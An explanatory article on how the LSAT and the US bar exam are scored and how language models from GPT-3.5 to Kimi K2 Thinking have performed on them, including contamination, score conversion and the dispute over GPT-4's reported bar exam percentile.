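# Language models on the LSAT and the bar exam: score conversion, contamination and what a perfect score shows

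## How the LSAT and the US bar exam are built and scored

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and the bar exam are the main tests people in the United States take to become lawyers. Law school applicants take the LSAT, which tests reasoning and reading and requires no knowledge of law. Law school graduates take the bar exam, which does test law, to get a license to practice. Since 2022, researchers and AI companies have also given both exams to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI published scores on both for its model GPT-4 in 2023, and a 2026 paper reported a perfect score on an official LSAT. Neither exam reports a plain percentage of correct answers, so interpreting a model's result requires some knowledge of the scoring.

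### What is at stake

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a nonprofit whose members are law schools, writes and runs the LSAT. About 124,000 people took the test between July 2024 and June 2025, the most in the seven years covered by *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2026). According to LSAC (2026), 98% of the students who started law school in 2025 had an LSAT score.

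Law schools want high LSAT scores, and no score is obviously high enough. Magoosh's *LSAT Scoring*, a guide from a test-preparation company, lists a median of 174 out of 180 at both Yale and Harvard for the class that entered in fall 2024, and 168 at George Washington. It also says that a score in the top quarter of a school's class often helps an applicant win a scholarship. The admissions advisers in Spivey Consulting's *August 2026 LSAT Changes with Ellen Cassidy and Graeme Blake* (2026) now routinely tell people with a 173 to retake the test if they are aiming for a top-ten school. LSAC's *Cautionary Guidance Concerning LSAT Scores and Related Services* strongly discourages schools from setting a minimum score.

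Each state sets a minimum passing score for the bar exam, and a candidate who passes by one point gets the same license as one who passes by fifty. Few candidates therefore have reason to aim for a very high score, whereas thousands of LSAT candidates spend months trying to get one. This difference matters when comparing a model with "the top 10%" of either group.

### The LSAT's format

The LSAT has four multiple-choice sections of 35 minutes each. Two are Logical Reasoning, each with 25 or 26 questions, mostly on short arguments. One is Reading Comprehension, with 27 questions on longer passages. The remaining section has 25 to 27 questions and is unscored. LSAC uses it to try out new questions, and candidates do not know which section it is. Each question has five options. Candidates also write an argumentative essay, which is unscored but which law schools can read.

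One of the scored sections used to be Analytical Reasoning, commonly called logic games. Each game gave a set of rules, such as who could sit next to whom at a table, and test-takers had to work out what must follow from them, usually by drawing a diagram. Test Ninjas, a preparation site, traces the section's end to a 2019 settlement between LSAC and two blind test-takers, in which LSAC agreed to look into alternatives. In August 2024, LSAC replaced the games with the second Logical Reasoning section.

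LSAC has fairly good evidence that the August 2024 format change did not make the LSAT easier, although the number of applicants with scores of 165 or more rose by 32% in the following admission cycle. LSAC's *August 2024* (2024) reports that first-time test takers' average score that month was within 0.04 points of the average a year earlier. In LSAC's *A Look at LSAT Scores Amid Format Changes* (2025), Anna Topczewski, LSAC's director of assessment sciences, adds that people who took the old format and then the new one improved by about as much as people who took the same format twice. She also points out that high scores began to rise in February 2024, six months before the change. Ellen Cassidy, an LSAT tutor interviewed on the Spivey Consulting podcast, is less convinced and thinks LSAC is still working out its score conversions for the new format.

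All of this evidence, however, comes from human test-takers. People who are good at logic games tend to be good at the rest of the test, so replacing that section hardly changes the average score. A language model's skills may not be correlated in the same way. LSAT results from 2023 and 2026 use the same scale but different mixes of questions, and a model that was bad at games and good at arguments would have scored higher after the change.

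Since August 2026, nearly all candidates have had to take the LSAT at a test center. For the previous six years, they could take it at home. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) states that the format and content stay the same.

### A question about playing cards

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reprints a fairly typical Logical Reasoning question from the official April 2025 test, along with the answers of eight language models.

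In the question, a researcher disputes some scholars' view that the first government outside China to issue paper currency was the colony of Massachusetts, in 1690. In 1685 the government of New France was too short of coins to pay its soldiers in Quebec, so it gave playing cards an official value and paid the soldiers with them. The soldiers could buy goods with the cards and, once the supply ships arrived from France, exchange them for coins. The candidate has to find the assumption that would make the researcher's conclusion follow.

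To prove the scholars wrong, the researcher needs a case of a government other than China's issuing paper currency before 1690. The story of New France in 1685 establishes everything except that the cards were paper. New France had a government, and the cards were currency because soldiers received them as pay and spent them in shops. The right answer completes the argument by stating that the playing cards in use in Quebec at the time were made of paper. The gap is easy to miss because most readers picture paper cards without noticing.

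The four wrong options all touch on the subject and leave the gap open:

- *China issued no paper currency in the 1600s.* The scholars have already set China aside.
- *Nobody in Massachusetts could get playing cards before 1690.* This has no bearing on what New France did.
- *Massachusetts did not issue its currency because of a coin shortage.* The dispute is over who was first, and the motive is irrelevant.
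- *Every government that issued paper currency in the 1600s left records of it.* This might help somebody prove that no earlier case existed. The researcher only has to produce one earlier case.

Six of Ku's eight models chose correctly. The two that failed were by far the smallest, and one of them chose the option about cards in Massachusetts, reasoning that the researcher's point would then hold. LSAT teachers distinguish an assumption that is enough to complete an argument from one that the argument needs. This question asks for the first kind, but two of the models that chose correctly, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, misread it as asking for the second. They still chose correctly because the sentence about paper happens to be both. On another question, the same confusion could lead to a wrong answer.

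### From correct answers to a score

A candidate's raw score is the number of questions they answer correctly. Every question counts the same, and LSAC tells candidates that it deducts no points for wrong answers, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank. On a test with 77 scored questions, such as the one from April 2025, a candidate who guessed blindly on every question would get about 15 right.

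LSAC then converts the raw score into a scaled score between 120 and 180, which is the number that candidates and law schools see. Each version of the test has its own conversion table, because some versions turn out slightly harder than others. The statistical adjustment behind these tables is called equating. An invented example shows the idea, with two versions of 77 questions each:

| Scaled score | Correct answers needed, easier version | Correct answers needed, harder version |
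|---|---|---|
| 150 | 45 | 42 |
| 160 | 58 | 55 |
| 170 | 69 | 67 |
| 180 | 77 | 75 |

Suppose Ana gets 57 questions right on the easier version and Ben gets 56 right on the harder one. Ana's scaled score is just below 160 and Ben's is just above it. The conversion is meant to give Ben the higher scaled score despite his lower raw score. As the bottom row shows, a candidate can miss two questions on the harder version and still get 180, so a "perfect score" may mean a perfect scaled score or a perfect raw score.

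Real differences between versions are usually small. In Topczewski's example, a 160 takes 56 correct answers on one version and 57 on another. Her team cannot find such a difference just by comparing averages, since a low average might come from hard questions or from a weak group of candidates. LSAC already knows how hard each question is because thousands of people have tried it in the unscored section, under exam conditions, before it counts.

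A percentile is the percentage of a group of test-takers, called the reference group, who scored lower than a given score. For the LSAT, the reference group is everyone who took the test in the previous three testing years, according to *How Is the LSAT Scored?* on LawHub, LSAC's preparation site. A percentile of 55 means that 55% of them scored lower.

A percentile can depend heavily on the choice of reference group. In Kelly and Morgan's figures, about 67% of the people who took the LSAT between July and September 2024 scored above 150, compared with about 52% between January and March 2025. A candidate with a 151 therefore beat about a third of the summer group and nearly half of the winter group. Equating does not remove this difference, because it keeps the meaning of the scaled score fixed while the test takers change. The average score also rose from 150.9 in 2018–2019 to 152.7 in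 2024–2025, and the scores spread out a little. The dispute over GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam is largely about reference groups.

### How precise an LSAT score is

A candidate who took another version of the LSAT next week would probably get a slightly different score. LSAC therefore sends law schools a score band with each score. The band extends one standard error of measurement above and below the score. The standard error is the typical distance between a person's score and the score a perfectly reliable test would give. LSAC's *LSAT Score Bands* describes the likely error only as no more than "a few points".

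It is possible to be more exact. Reliability, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how far repeated testing would reproduce the same results, and Topczewski puts the LSAT's at 0.90 or above in every year. The standard formula multiplies the spread of the scores by the square root of one minus the reliability. Kelly and Morgan give a standard deviation of 10.96 points for 2024–2025, so:

standard error = 10.96 × √(1 − 0.90) ≈ 3.5 points

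That is roughly the upper limit for the standard error, since a higher reliability would make it smaller. For years the usual figure was about 2.6 points, which with today's spread of scores would correspond to a reliability of about 0.94. Mike Spivey and the tutor Graeme Blake still use plus or minus three points on the Spivey Consulting podcast. With a standard error of three points, about two thirds of scores fall within three points of the test taker's true score.

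Some of this error comes from things that do not affect a language model, such as being hungry or ill on the day. Some comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and this affects models too. A gap of a point or two between two models on a single LSAT is therefore very weak evidence of which is better.

### The bar exam

Each state licenses its own lawyers, but most now use the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners writes. The exam takes two days and is half multiple choice and half written.

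The multiple-choice half is the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), with 200 questions on subjects such as contracts, evidence and criminal law. A typical question describes a dispute in a paragraph and asks how a court should rule. Unlike an LSAT question, it is very hard to answer correctly without knowing the relevant legal rule. The written half consists of six short essays, the Multistate Essay Examination (MEE), and two longer practical tasks, the Multistate Performance Test (MPT). Each practical task provides a file of facts and a small library of statutes and cases containing all the law required. The candidate uses them to draft a document that a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo or a letter to a client.

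The total score is out of 400, with half from the MBE, 30% from the essays and 20% from the practical tasks. Most states that use the exam set their pass mark between 260 and 270, so a 268 passes in New York but fails in Texas. These scores are also scaled, so a 268 does not mean that the candidate got 67% of the exam right. Examiners equate the MBE from one sitting to the next, much as LSAC does with the LSAT. Graders in each state mark the essays against others from the same sitting, and the state then converts the marks to the MBE's scale. A language model's essay is graded outside a real sitting, without that pool of essays for comparison, so its place on the 400-point scale is partly guesswork.

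The NextGen bar exam is replacing the older exam. A first group of states and territories gave it in July 2026, and the older exam is due to end in 2028. NextGen takes nine hours instead of twelve and drops the division into MBE, MEE and MPT. It keeps multiple-choice questions and practical tasks, and adds sets of mixed questions, each about one client's situation. It requires less memorized law and puts more weight on skills such as research, negotiation and advising clients. It also has a new scale, so a model's score out of 400 applies only to the older exam.

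### When the candidate is a language model

Developers train language models on text, much of it from the internet, where old exam questions are available. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in that training data. A contaminated model may have memorized an answer that a human candidate would have to work out.

The simplest precaution against contamination is to use a test newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its developer gives as the end of its training data. LSAC sells many past tests for practice as PrepTests and releases recent ones as disclosed tests, with answers and a conversion table. Ku chose the disclosed test from April 2025 because all eight models had earlier cutoffs, the latest being March 2025. An earlier cutoff gives less protection than it appears to, because the questions exist before the test's official date. LSAC has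 already tried them out on candidates, and Spivey describes 80 or more stolen test forms whose questions later appear on real exams.

All eight of Ku's models are also reasoning models, which GPT-4 in 2023 was not. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a thinking trace, before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 shows users the full trace, while OpenAI's GPT-5 shows only a summary.

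## The scores reported for language models so far

Before anyone gave a language model a whole LSAT, researchers used LSAT questions in bulk to train and test much narrower systems.

### Datasets made from LSAT questions

ReClor contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT and the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. AR-LSAT, from 2021, covers the logic games. AGIEval, which Microsoft researchers released in 2023, combines questions from all parts of the LSAT with questions from other exams, such as the SAT and China's college entrance exam. Researchers report the percentage of correct answers on these datasets and do not convert it to the LSAT's 120–180 scale.

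ReClor keeps the answers to its test questions secret, so a team has to submit its system's choices to an official leaderboard to get a score. The test has an easy part, made up of questions a model can answer from the options alone, without reading the argument, and a hard part, made up of the rest. A system that does well only on the easy part has probably learned how test writers phrase right and wrong answers.

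Microsoft Research's *Microsoft LReasoner leads the ReClor challenge on logical reasoning* (2021) describes a system designed for this kind of question. Suppose a passage states that people without keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and that people who can't use a computer can't type an essay. LReasoner turns the two statements into formulas:

no keyboarding skills → can't use a computer

can't use a computer → can't type an essay

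It then derives a third statement, that people without keyboarding skills can't type an essay, and adds it to the passage as an English sentence. A language model compares the answer options with this longer text. The researchers also trained the model on altered passages in which they had deleted, negated or reversed a condition. This taught it to distinguish "if A then B" from "if B then A", which look almost the same.

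LReasoner led the ReClor leaderboard in June 2021, and Microsoft reported that it significantly outperformed humans. Those humans were ten college students, who are easier to beat than applicants who have spent months preparing. LReasoner had also been specially trained for one type of question. The models that came next were general-purpose chatbots and related models, with no special preparation for either exam.

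### GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice bar exam

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bommarito and Katz tested a closely related model on the MBE (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). The model was text-davinci-003, one of several called GPT-3.5. They bought official practice material from the National Conference of Bar Examiners for about $300 and used a full practice exam dated 2019.

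In one of the examiners' public sample questions, a man sues a railroad after a train hits his car, and the case depends on whether the train sounded its whistle. A neighbor is ready to testify that the train always whistles at that crossing when she is home. The court can hear her even though she didn't see the accident, because US evidence rules allow a party to use an organization's routine practice to show what it did on a particular occasion.

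Bommarito and Katz tried seven types of prompt. Some asked for a single letter, some also asked for an explanation, and others asked the model to rank the options. They also varied settings such as how randomly the model chose its words, and ran 107 practice exams in total. The best prompt asked for the top three choices in order, and GPT-3.5's first choice was right 50.3% of the time. Blind guessing would give 25%, the average human candidate gets 68%, and a candidate needs roughly 58–62% to be on course to pass in many states. GPT-3.5 reached that level in evidence (63%) and torts (62%), but got only 35% in criminal law.

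The 50.3% is somewhat inflated because Bommarito and Katz used the same exam to choose the best prompt and to report its score. Their later paper on GPT-4, written with coauthors, gives comparable figures of 42–46% without this selection.

Bommarito and Katz were also impressed by the model's second and third choices. The right answer was among its top two 71% of the time and its top three 88% of the time, and they compared these figures with chance rates of 50% and 75%. That comparison is too generous, because the first choice was already right half the time. If the model had picked its second choice at random from the remaining three options, the right answer would have been in its top two about 67% of the time:

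50.3% + (49.7% ÷ 3) ≈ 67%

The same calculation gives about 83% for the top three. The model's backup choices were therefore better than random, but not by much.

The researchers further trained six versions of the model on 200 practice questions, and all six did worse than the original. They still predicted, based partly on what they had heard about GPT-4, that a language model might pass the MBE within 0 to 18 months, and one did about three months later.

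### GPT-4 on the whole bar exam

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and the model's bar exam result was part of the launch event, according to *Just the Beginning*, an article from Chicago-Kent College of Law. The study behind the result, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a journal a year later. Katz teaches at Chicago-Kent. For the multiple-choice half of the exam, the MBE, the researchers used a newer official practice exam, the first that the examiners had designed to mimic a full-length MBE. They gave the models no worked examples, ran each combination of prompt and settings three times, and reported the average.

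GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, ChatGPT got 49.2% and text-davinci-003 got 45.1%. An older model, text-davinci-001, got 34.2%, and three smaller ones scored below the 25% expected from guessing. All the models took the same exam, so their scores can be compared directly.

The very low scores are probably not a good measure of legal knowledge. One small model, Ada, got 8.5%, far below random guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, describes progress from "zero percent" for GPT-2 to nearly 76% for GPT-4 in about four years. GPT-2 has no score in the paper because it could not process the prompts consistently, so some of the early progress was in following instructions.

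GPT-4's scores varied by subject. It got 88% in contracts and 85% in evidence, above the human averages of 70% and 65%. It scored below the human average in constitutional law (69% against 72%) and torts (65% against 71%). Its lowest score was 61% in civil procedure, which is also the hardest subject for humans.

Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the essays and practical tasks from the July 2022 exam, and two of them marked the answers. Adding the written half to the multiple-choice half gave these totals:

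| Part of the exam | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MBE (200 points) | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (120 points) | 84 | 60 |
| Practical tasks (80 points) | 56 | 37 |
| Total (400 points) | 297 | 213 |

A 297 would pass in every state that uses the exam. Arizona, with the highest pass mark at the time, required 273.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298. OpenAI explains in an appendix that its collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and CodeX, a Stanford research center, ran the bar exam. Katz and his coauthors came from those two organizations, so the evidence for GPT-4's bar result is essentially one study rather than two. They tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's help.

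The "75%" often quoted with this result also has two meanings. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the MBE questions correctly. OpenAI lists 74.5% for the whole exam, which is 298 of the 400 scaled points. OpenAI also placed the score around the 90th percentile, which later researchers disputed.

### OpenAI's procedure and GPT-4's LSAT score

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on more than 30 other exams and contests, from high school biology to sommelier theory. It did not train the model specifically for these exams. It took the questions from recent, publicly available official exams or from practice books for 2022–2023.

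OpenAI obtained two versions of most multiple-choice exams. Its researchers tried different prompts and settings on the first version to settle their method. They then ran the model once on the second version and reported that score. This avoids the problem with the 50.3%, because the researchers could not pick the prompt that happened to suit the final exam.

The prompt began with worked examples. The sample prompt that OpenAI published, for an art history exam, has five questions, each with an explanation and the correct letter, followed by the real question. GPT-4 had to write an explanation of up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, before choosing a letter. (A token is a word or part of a word.) So GPT-4 already did some written reasoning before it answered, although OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length, as it later did with o1.

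GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT and GPT-3.5 scored 149. OpenAI estimated that these scores were at the 88th and 40th percentiles. "GPT-3.5" refers to ChatGPT here but to text-davinci-003 in the bar exam papers. GPT-4 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly. OpenAI does not name the test, but having 100 scored questions suggests an older format with logic games. In its own check, OpenAI found that 39% of the questions overlapped with GPT-4's training data.

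GPT-4 scored 161 without image input, two points lower than with it. This gap is probably mostly noise, because the LSAT is almost entirely text and a model that answers about three quarters of 100 questions correctly will typically vary by around four questions from one test to another.

OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with its base model, the version before the final stage of training, which uses human feedback to shape the model's answers. Averaged over all the multiple-choice exams, the base model scored 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. On the LSAT they scored 67% and 72%, a difference of five questions. GPT-4's exam ability therefore seems to have come mostly from pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

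### From GPT-4 to o1

By the summer of 2024, several developers had models at about GPT-4's level on the LSAT or a little above. *Human Proficiency Exam on LSAT*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists figures from July 2024. Meta's largest Llama 3 model answered 81.1% of the questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 77.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 54.3%. All four had worked examples in the prompt. Because these are percentages of correct answers, the comparable figure for GPT-4 is its 76%, not its scaled score of 163 or its 88th percentile, and even the 76% may come from a different set of questions.

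The bar exam evidence from that summer is more limited. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword (2024)* tested GPT-4o on 20 sample MBE questions, and the model got 15 right. The paper compares this 75% with GPT-4's 75.7% on a full practice exam and concludes that the two models perform about equally well. Twenty questions are too few to support that conclusion, because a model that would get 60% right in the long run could plausibly get 15 out of 20, and so could one that would get 85%.

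The next large jump came in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve the model's chain of thought. The model learned to break hard steps into easier ones, notice mistakes and try another approach. Its results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

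o1 got almost all of the LSAT questions right, according to the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress*, which the advocacy group published a week after the release. The group put this at the 98th or 99th percentile. That percentile is the group's own estimate from past LSAT data.

OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise, and it reported scores both for single attempts and for the most common answer among 64 attempts. The scoring method can make a large difference. On the AIME, a difficult math contest for high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. o1's score rose to 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and to 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts and used a trained scoring function to choose among them. A person taking the LSAT submits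 only one set of answers, so a model's single-attempt score is the fairer comparison.

### Who still reports these exams

The LSAT and the bar exam seem to have become much less prominent in developers' announcements since GPT-4, but the evidence on current practice is weak. LLM Stats' *LSAT*, a leaderboard page that was online in 2026, lists only GPT-4. Such sites include only the results somebody has entered, and this one lacks the 2024 scores for Llama 3 and Claude. It also gives GPT-4's score as 88.0%, which is almost certainly the percentile OpenAI reported, since GPT-4 answered 76% of the questions correctly.

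A developer has reason to lose interest in the LSAT when the best models miss only one or two questions, because the test no longer separates them. OpenAI said the same of two popular math benchmarks in its o1 announcement. The perfect score for the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking came from a paper by the researcher Ku in April 2026, not from the model's developer.

Researchers still use the MBE as a source of legal questions. *EvidenceRL (2026)*, a paper on training models to stay consistent with evidence, includes a bar exam task in which the model gives an answer letter and a paragraph of legal reasoning. The accuracy score depends only on the letter.

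*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes a model that the legal information company Thomson Reuters built by further training an open model from China. The paper's main table has ten rows of legal results, for tasks such as summarizing documents, understanding contracts and doing long research projects, but no separate row for the bar exam. Thomson Reuters sells tools to lawyers, and these tasks are closer to what those customers want than the bar exam is.

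### How far the scores can be compared

The main results use different questions, prompts and units:

| Date | Model | Questions and method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | MBE practice exam; best of seven prompts | 50.3% correct | Bommarito and Katz |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Newer MBE practice exam; average of runs | 45.1% correct | Katz and colleagues |
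| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Same newer exam and method | 75.7% correct | Katz and colleagues |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | LSAT; worked examples | 149 | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | LSAT, 100 questions; worked examples, one final run | 163 (76% correct) | OpenAI |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 405B | LSAT questions; worked examples | 81.1% correct | Wizwand |
| September 2024 | o1 | LSAT questions; long reasoning | Almost all correct | Center for AI Policy |
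| April 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | April 2025 LSAT, 77 questions; one-line prompt | All correct | Ku |

The first two rows are both for GPT-3.5, tested a few months apart, and the score falls by five points. Katz and colleagues attribute the drop to the selection of the best prompt in the first test and to possible differences between the two practice exams. Scores in individual subjects changed much more, with evidence falling from 63% to 46% and criminal law rising from 35% to 50%. Each subject has only about 25 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the score a lot. GPT-4's apparent strength in contracts and weakness in torts may also be due to chance.

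The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is much too large to explain in this way. GPT-4 scored about 30 points higher on the MBE, with the same questions and method, and 14 scaled points higher on the LSAT. Prompting is also unlikely to explain the later gains, since GPT-4 needed worked examples to get 76% on the LSAT and Kimi K2 Thinking got every question right after a one-line request. General-purpose models went from failing the multiple-choice bar exam to passing it in a few months, and from missing a quarter of LSAT questions to missing almost none in about a year and a half.

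Each later step is much harder to measure. Between GPT-4's 163 and the perfect score of 2026, LSAC removed the logic games, developers trained models to reason at length, and testers changed the prompts. A difference of a few points between two rows of the table could come from any of these. Finding out which of two models is better requires giving both the same questions in the same way, as Katz and colleagues did with their series of GPT models.

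## Turning correct answers into scaled scores and percentiles

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on the bar exam spread quickly, and Forbes reported in a headline that the model beat 90% of lawyers trying to pass. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) calculated that the same answers can also put GPT-4 at the 68th, 62nd or 45th percentile, depending on whom it is compared with. He first accepted OpenAI's score of 298 out of 400 and recalculated only the percentile, then examined the score itself.

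### Where the 90th percentile came from

The scoring appendix in OpenAI's technical report cites published score distributions for exams such as the SAT and the GRE. Martínez checked these references and found nothing about the bar exam. OpenAI had no official source to cite because the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not release percentiles for the UBE. States almost always publish only pass rates, since passing is all that counts for a license.

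The best evidence of where OpenAI got its bar exam percentiles is a footnote in an early draft of Katz and colleagues' paper on GPT-4. The footnote refers to a percentile chart from a recent exam, "generally available online", which would put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 close to the 90th. OpenAI lists the two models at about the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it probably relied on this footnote or the same chart.

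The best-known charts online come from Illinois. Until 2019 the state ran its own bar exam, which was similar to the UBE, and published a percentile chart after each sitting. On the February 2019 chart, 300 is at the 90th percentile and 290 is at the 85th, so GPT-4's 298 would be at about the 89th, which fits the footnote. On the July 2018 chart, the same score would be at about the 68th.

The February and July sittings attract different people. Most law students graduate in spring and take the exam in July, and many February candidates failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median candidate scored about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on the July one. GPT-4 may well have beaten nearly 90% of a group of bar candidates,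 most of whom had probably failed the exam before.

OpenAI called its percentiles conservative because it reports the lower end when a score covers a range of percentiles. This matters for an exam like AP Biology, where 15% of candidates get the top mark, so GPT-4's top mark is reported as the 85th percentile. The rule doesn't correct for a percentile chart based on an unrepresentative group of test takers.

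OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, the 10th percentile, was also too high. ChatGPT's score of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile on the February chart and the 1st on the July chart. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore still very large on Martínez's figures, from the 1st percentile of July candidates to the 68th.

### Comparing GPT-4 with first-timers

The July chart is also flawed, because it covers one state's old exam and because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters, who score around 16 points below first-timers on the MBE. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time UBE takers, but nobody publishes the distribution of their scores, so he estimated it.

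Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Such a curve is defined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The examiners report a mean MBE score of 143.8 for first-time takers. States scale the written half to match the MBE, so Martínez used the same mean for both halves, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam.

He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the pass rate of its first-timers, because New York has more candidates than any other state. The share of people who fail shows how far the pass mark lies below the mean, measured in standard deviations. This distance is called z, and it is negative for a mark below the mean. The formula is:

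standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

New York's pass mark is 266. If 27% of first-timers failed, for example, the pass mark would be about 0.61 standard deviations below the mean. That gap is 21.6 points, so the standard deviation would be 21.6 ÷ 0.61, or about 35. The percentiles in Martínez's paper also fit a standard deviation of about 35.

GPT-4's place on the curve follows from these numbers:

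(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.30

GPT-4's score is 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, 61.7% of scores are lower than that, so GPT-4 is at about the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

Martínez then removed everyone with a score below 270, the most common pass mark, in order to compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers. On the same curve, 30.8% of first-timers score below 270 and 69.2% pass. The 61.7% whom GPT-4 beat include all of those who failed, so its percentile among the people who passed is:

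(0.617 − 0.308) ÷ 0.692 ≈ 0.45

Martínez gives this result as the 45th percentile in his main results table but as the 48th in his abstract. The abstract probably uses the percentile for the nearest round score, 300, which is the 48th according to both the formula and another of his tables.

He also ranked the two halves of the exam separately, with 158 points for the multiple-choice half and 140 for the written half:

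| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

### How far to trust the estimates

The 62nd-percentile estimate changes only slightly with the assumed standard deviation. It would be the 64th percentile with a standard deviation of 30 and the 60th with 40. The true standard deviation is probably a little under 35, because Martínez's percentiles for each half of the exam fit a standard deviation of about 17.7, and two halves with that spread add up to 35 only if every candidate does equally well on both. A more realistic standard deviation of 32 would put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 47th of those who passed.

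An error in the mean would change GPT-4's percentile more. Martínez combined a national mean with a pass rate from New York, and New York's candidates may be stronger or weaker than average. If the true mean were five points lower, GPT-4 would be at the 67th percentile. It would be at the 90th only if the mean were about 253, which is below the pass mark in most states.

The 15th percentile for the written half is less certain. Martínez counted candidates as passing that half only if they scored at least 135 on it, half of the 270 needed to pass the exam. A candidate with 130 on the written half and 145 on the MBE passes with a total of 275. GPT-4's essays received higher marks than this candidate's, but the calculation leaves the candidate out. Martínez concedes that the assumption is implausible and expects the errors on the two halves to balance, but they probably do not balance exactly.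 If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.7, which is a guess, GPT-4's essays would be at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, still far below its 70th or so on multiple choice.

A claim about typical bar candidates should compare GPT-4 with July candidates or first-timers, and a claim about lawyers should compare it with people who passed. GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of those who passed, though they had little reason to aim much above the pass mark. No percentile is needed to judge whether GPT-4 scored high enough for a license, because 298 is above the pass mark everywhere.

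### Repeating the multiple-choice test

Martínez also tested whether GPT-4 scores about 76% on the MBE. He bought official questions and closely followed the procedure of Katz and colleagues, who had run the model 18 times with two prompts and three temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Martínez added two temperatures and ran each combination of prompt and temperature five times, for 50 runs.

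GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature nor asking the model to explain its answer made a significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations were all between 75.0% and 76.6%. This is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had seen the questions in training.

Converting the percentage to the MBE's scale was less exact. On a 200-question exam, 75.6% is about 151 correct answers. Martínez multiplied this by 190/200, which gives about 144, and looked up the result in an unofficial chart from the tutoring company JD Advising. The company drew on official data, but examiners equate each version of the MBE separately, and a general chart cannot account for those differences. The resulting scaled score of 158 could easily be a few points off.

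The two prompts in this replication were very similar. Both told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, and both asked for its top three choices in a set format. In a further experiment, Martínez compared two much more different prompts:

| Prompt | Correct answers | Scaled score | Percentile of first-timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please answer the following question", with no other help | 70.9% | About 150 | 64th |
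| Best settings from the replication, plus several worked examples | 79.5% | About 164 | 87th |

If the written half adds 140 points to each scaled score, GPT-4's total would be 290 with the bare prompt and 304 with the fuller one. On Martínez's curve for first-timers, these totals are at about the 53rd and 68th percentiles. The wording of the prompt therefore affected GPT-4's percentile nearly as much as the choice to compare it with first-timers or with people who passed.

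The two prompts differed in several ways, so it is unclear from the experiment which part of the fuller prompt helped. Worked examples probably account for much of the improvement. Human candidates also study sample questions with explanations before the exam, so the higher figure is a reasonable measure of what GPT-4 could do. The lower figure is closer to what someone would have got by just pasting a question into the model.

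### Marking GPT-4's essays

The written half accounts for 140 of GPT-4's 298 points, and those points rest on much weaker evidence than the rest. Two of the study's authors, both lawyers, marked the model's answers. Martínez objects that, unlike in the official procedure, they had no rubric, were not trained markers and did not mark blind at first.

Official graders receive a point sheet for each question, which covers the legal issues and the analysis that the drafters had in mind. For the essays, they also receive guidelines on what separates one mark from the next. Katz and colleagues did not report using a rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, which were written by candidates who passed. Maryland does not publish the marks for these answers and warns that they are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. A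 reader who judges GPT-4's essay to be about as good as one of them therefore may still not know whether it deserves a four or a six.

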